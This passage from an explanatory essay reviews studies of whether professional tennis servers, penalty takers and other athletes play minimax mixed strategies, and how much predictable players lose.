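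Anderson and colleagues modelled a whole service game, the run of points in which one player serves. Their data come from a volunteer project that records every shot in professional matches, including serves aimed at the receiver's body. The model lets the server's chances depend on the score and on the directions of the two previous first serves. In equilibrium, all three serve directions should give the server the same chance of winning the game in each of these situations. They rejected this prediction for most of the elite pairs they studied, including pairs with Roger Federer, Rafael Nadal and Novak Djokovic.

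Their results may be consistent with those of Gauriot and colleagues. If serving left is better after one sequence of serves and worse after another, the differences could cancel out in a test that ignores the sequence. The receivers would then be right on average but still make mistakes in particular situations.

### Penalty kicks

A penalty kick is closer to a single stage game, because the ball takes only about 0.3 seconds to reach the goal and the goalkeeper has to choose a side without waiting to see where it goes. Palacios-Huerta (2003), in *Professionals Play Minimax*, collected 1,417 penalties from professional matches between 1995 and 2000, mostly in Italy, Spain and England. Kickers scored 80 per cent of them. These are the scoring rates when both players chose a side, as seen by the goalkeeper:

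| | Goalkeeper goes left | Goalkeeper goes right |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Kick to the left** | 55% | 94% |
| **Kick to the right** | 96% | 71% |

The table is cyclic. Palacios-Huerta focused on 22 kickers and 20 goalkeepers, each involved in at least 30 penalties. He found that success rates were statistically the same for both sides and that players' choices were independent of their earlier ones. He could reject equal scoring rates at the 5 per cent level for only two of the kickers. Both predictions therefore held, unlike in tennis. Timing may partly explain the independence, since thirty penalties in five years is about one every two months, whereas a tennis player serves again within a minute.

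Palacios-Huerta says that his tests have substantial power, but this can only be true of the players taken together. A kicker with 30 penalties, 15 to each side, could easily score 15 percentage points more on one side by luck. A test of that kicker alone would usually miss a true difference of 20 points. Gauriot and colleagues add that the kickers faced many goalkeepers, and the right proportions may differ by opponent.

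Pierre-André Chiappori, Steven Levitt and Timothy Groseclose (2002) had tried to address this problem by working out which predictions still hold when data from different players are combined. They used 459 penalties from the French and Italian leagues and included kicks to the centre. As equilibrium predicts, kickers chose the centre more often than goalkeepers stayed there. Their evidence on equal scoring rates is weaker. Of the 27 kickers with at least five penalties, five failed the test of equal scoring rates at the 10 per cent level, compared with about three expected by chance.

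Kickers may use the centre too rarely. In Palacios-Huerta's data, they chose it for 7.5 per cent of their kicks and scored about 87 per cent of the time, compared with just under 80 per cent for the sides. With only about 106 kicks to the centre, the difference could be luck. Santos (2024), in *Optimal Strategies in the Penalty Kick Game in Soccer*, analysed 1,083 penalties with a model in which either player can wait for a sign of what the other will do. He found that players did not always play optimally and that goalkeepers deviated most often.

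### Do athletes take the skill with them?

Professionals who learn to mix well on the pitch might also do so in a laboratory. In *Experientia Docet*, Palacios-Huerta and Volij (2008) had professional footballers play a two-by-two game with the same structure as a penalty kick, and their choices were very close to equilibrium. Unlike students, the footballers also did well in O'Neill's card game, which has no obvious connection with football.

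Gauriot and colleagues report two replies from 2010. Steven Levitt, John List and David Reiley could not replicate the result with professionals in their own laboratory. John Wooders reanalysed the footballers' choices and argued that the choices were inconsistent with equilibrium after all. The claim that the skill transfers therefore rests on one disputed experiment. The tennis results don't depend on that claim, since players might mix well when serving even if they can't do so with cards.

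### What did predictable players lose?

In O'Neill's experiment, predictable players lost very little because their opponents didn't exploit them. First players won 41 per cent of rounds, one point more than in equilibrium. They would have won about 47 per cent if each had known how often the opponent would pick the Joker over the whole session and had always played the best card against that frequency. This estimate assumes that the opponents spread their other choices evenly over the number cards. Even against perfect randomisers, such hindsight would add about three percentage points to the first players' win rate.

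The clearest missed chance was in the fourth pair. The second player picked the Joker 72 per cent of the time. The first player picked it only a third of the time, winning 83 per cent of those rounds, and won 44 of the 105 rounds overall. Picking the Joker every time would have won 76 rounds if the second player had kept playing the same way, which at five cents a round would have earned another $1.60.

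Switching serves too often also loses the server few points. In the illustrative tennis table, a server might use the equilibrium proportions overall but switch as often as the average man in Gauriot and colleagues' data. A receiver who knew this could lean left after every serve to the right and right after every serve to the left. This would reduce the server's share of points from 65 to about 64 per cent. If every point were alike, the receiver would win fewer than two extra games in every hundred.

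In *Professionals Do Not Play Minimax*, Kovash and Levitt studied more than three million pitches in Major League Baseball and 125,000 plays in the National Football League. Both predictions failed. Pitchers threw too many fastballs, football teams passed too rarely, and both switched between their options too often. Kovash and Levitt roughly estimate that correcting these errors could be worth up to two extra wins a year to a baseball team and more than half a win a season to a football team.

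The largest estimates come from Anderson and colleagues. They calculated the best way for each server to exploit an opponent who keeps playing as before, and found an improvement for all 99 combinations of server, receiver and court surface they examined. Nadal's chance of winning a service game against Djokovic would rise from 71 to about 91.5 per cent. Small advantages on each point add up over a game, so a server who wins 55 per cent of points instead of 50 wins 62 per cent of service games instead of 50.

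Even so, the estimate for Nadal is hard to believe. If his chance of winning were the same on every point, it would have to rise from about 59 to 71 per cent to match the estimate. In the illustrative table, a server who always knew which way the receiver was leaning would gain only ten percentage points, from 65 to 75 per cent. Anderson and colleagues checked whether errors in their estimates could explain the gains by testing the new strategies against 500 random variations. But they centred the variations on the same estimates they had used to calculate the strategies, so some upward bias probably remains.

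They also don't recommend that players use these strategies, because most of the strategies prescribe a definite direction in each situation, which a receiver would eventually learn. They suggest a field experiment to find out how much a server could gain before that happened.
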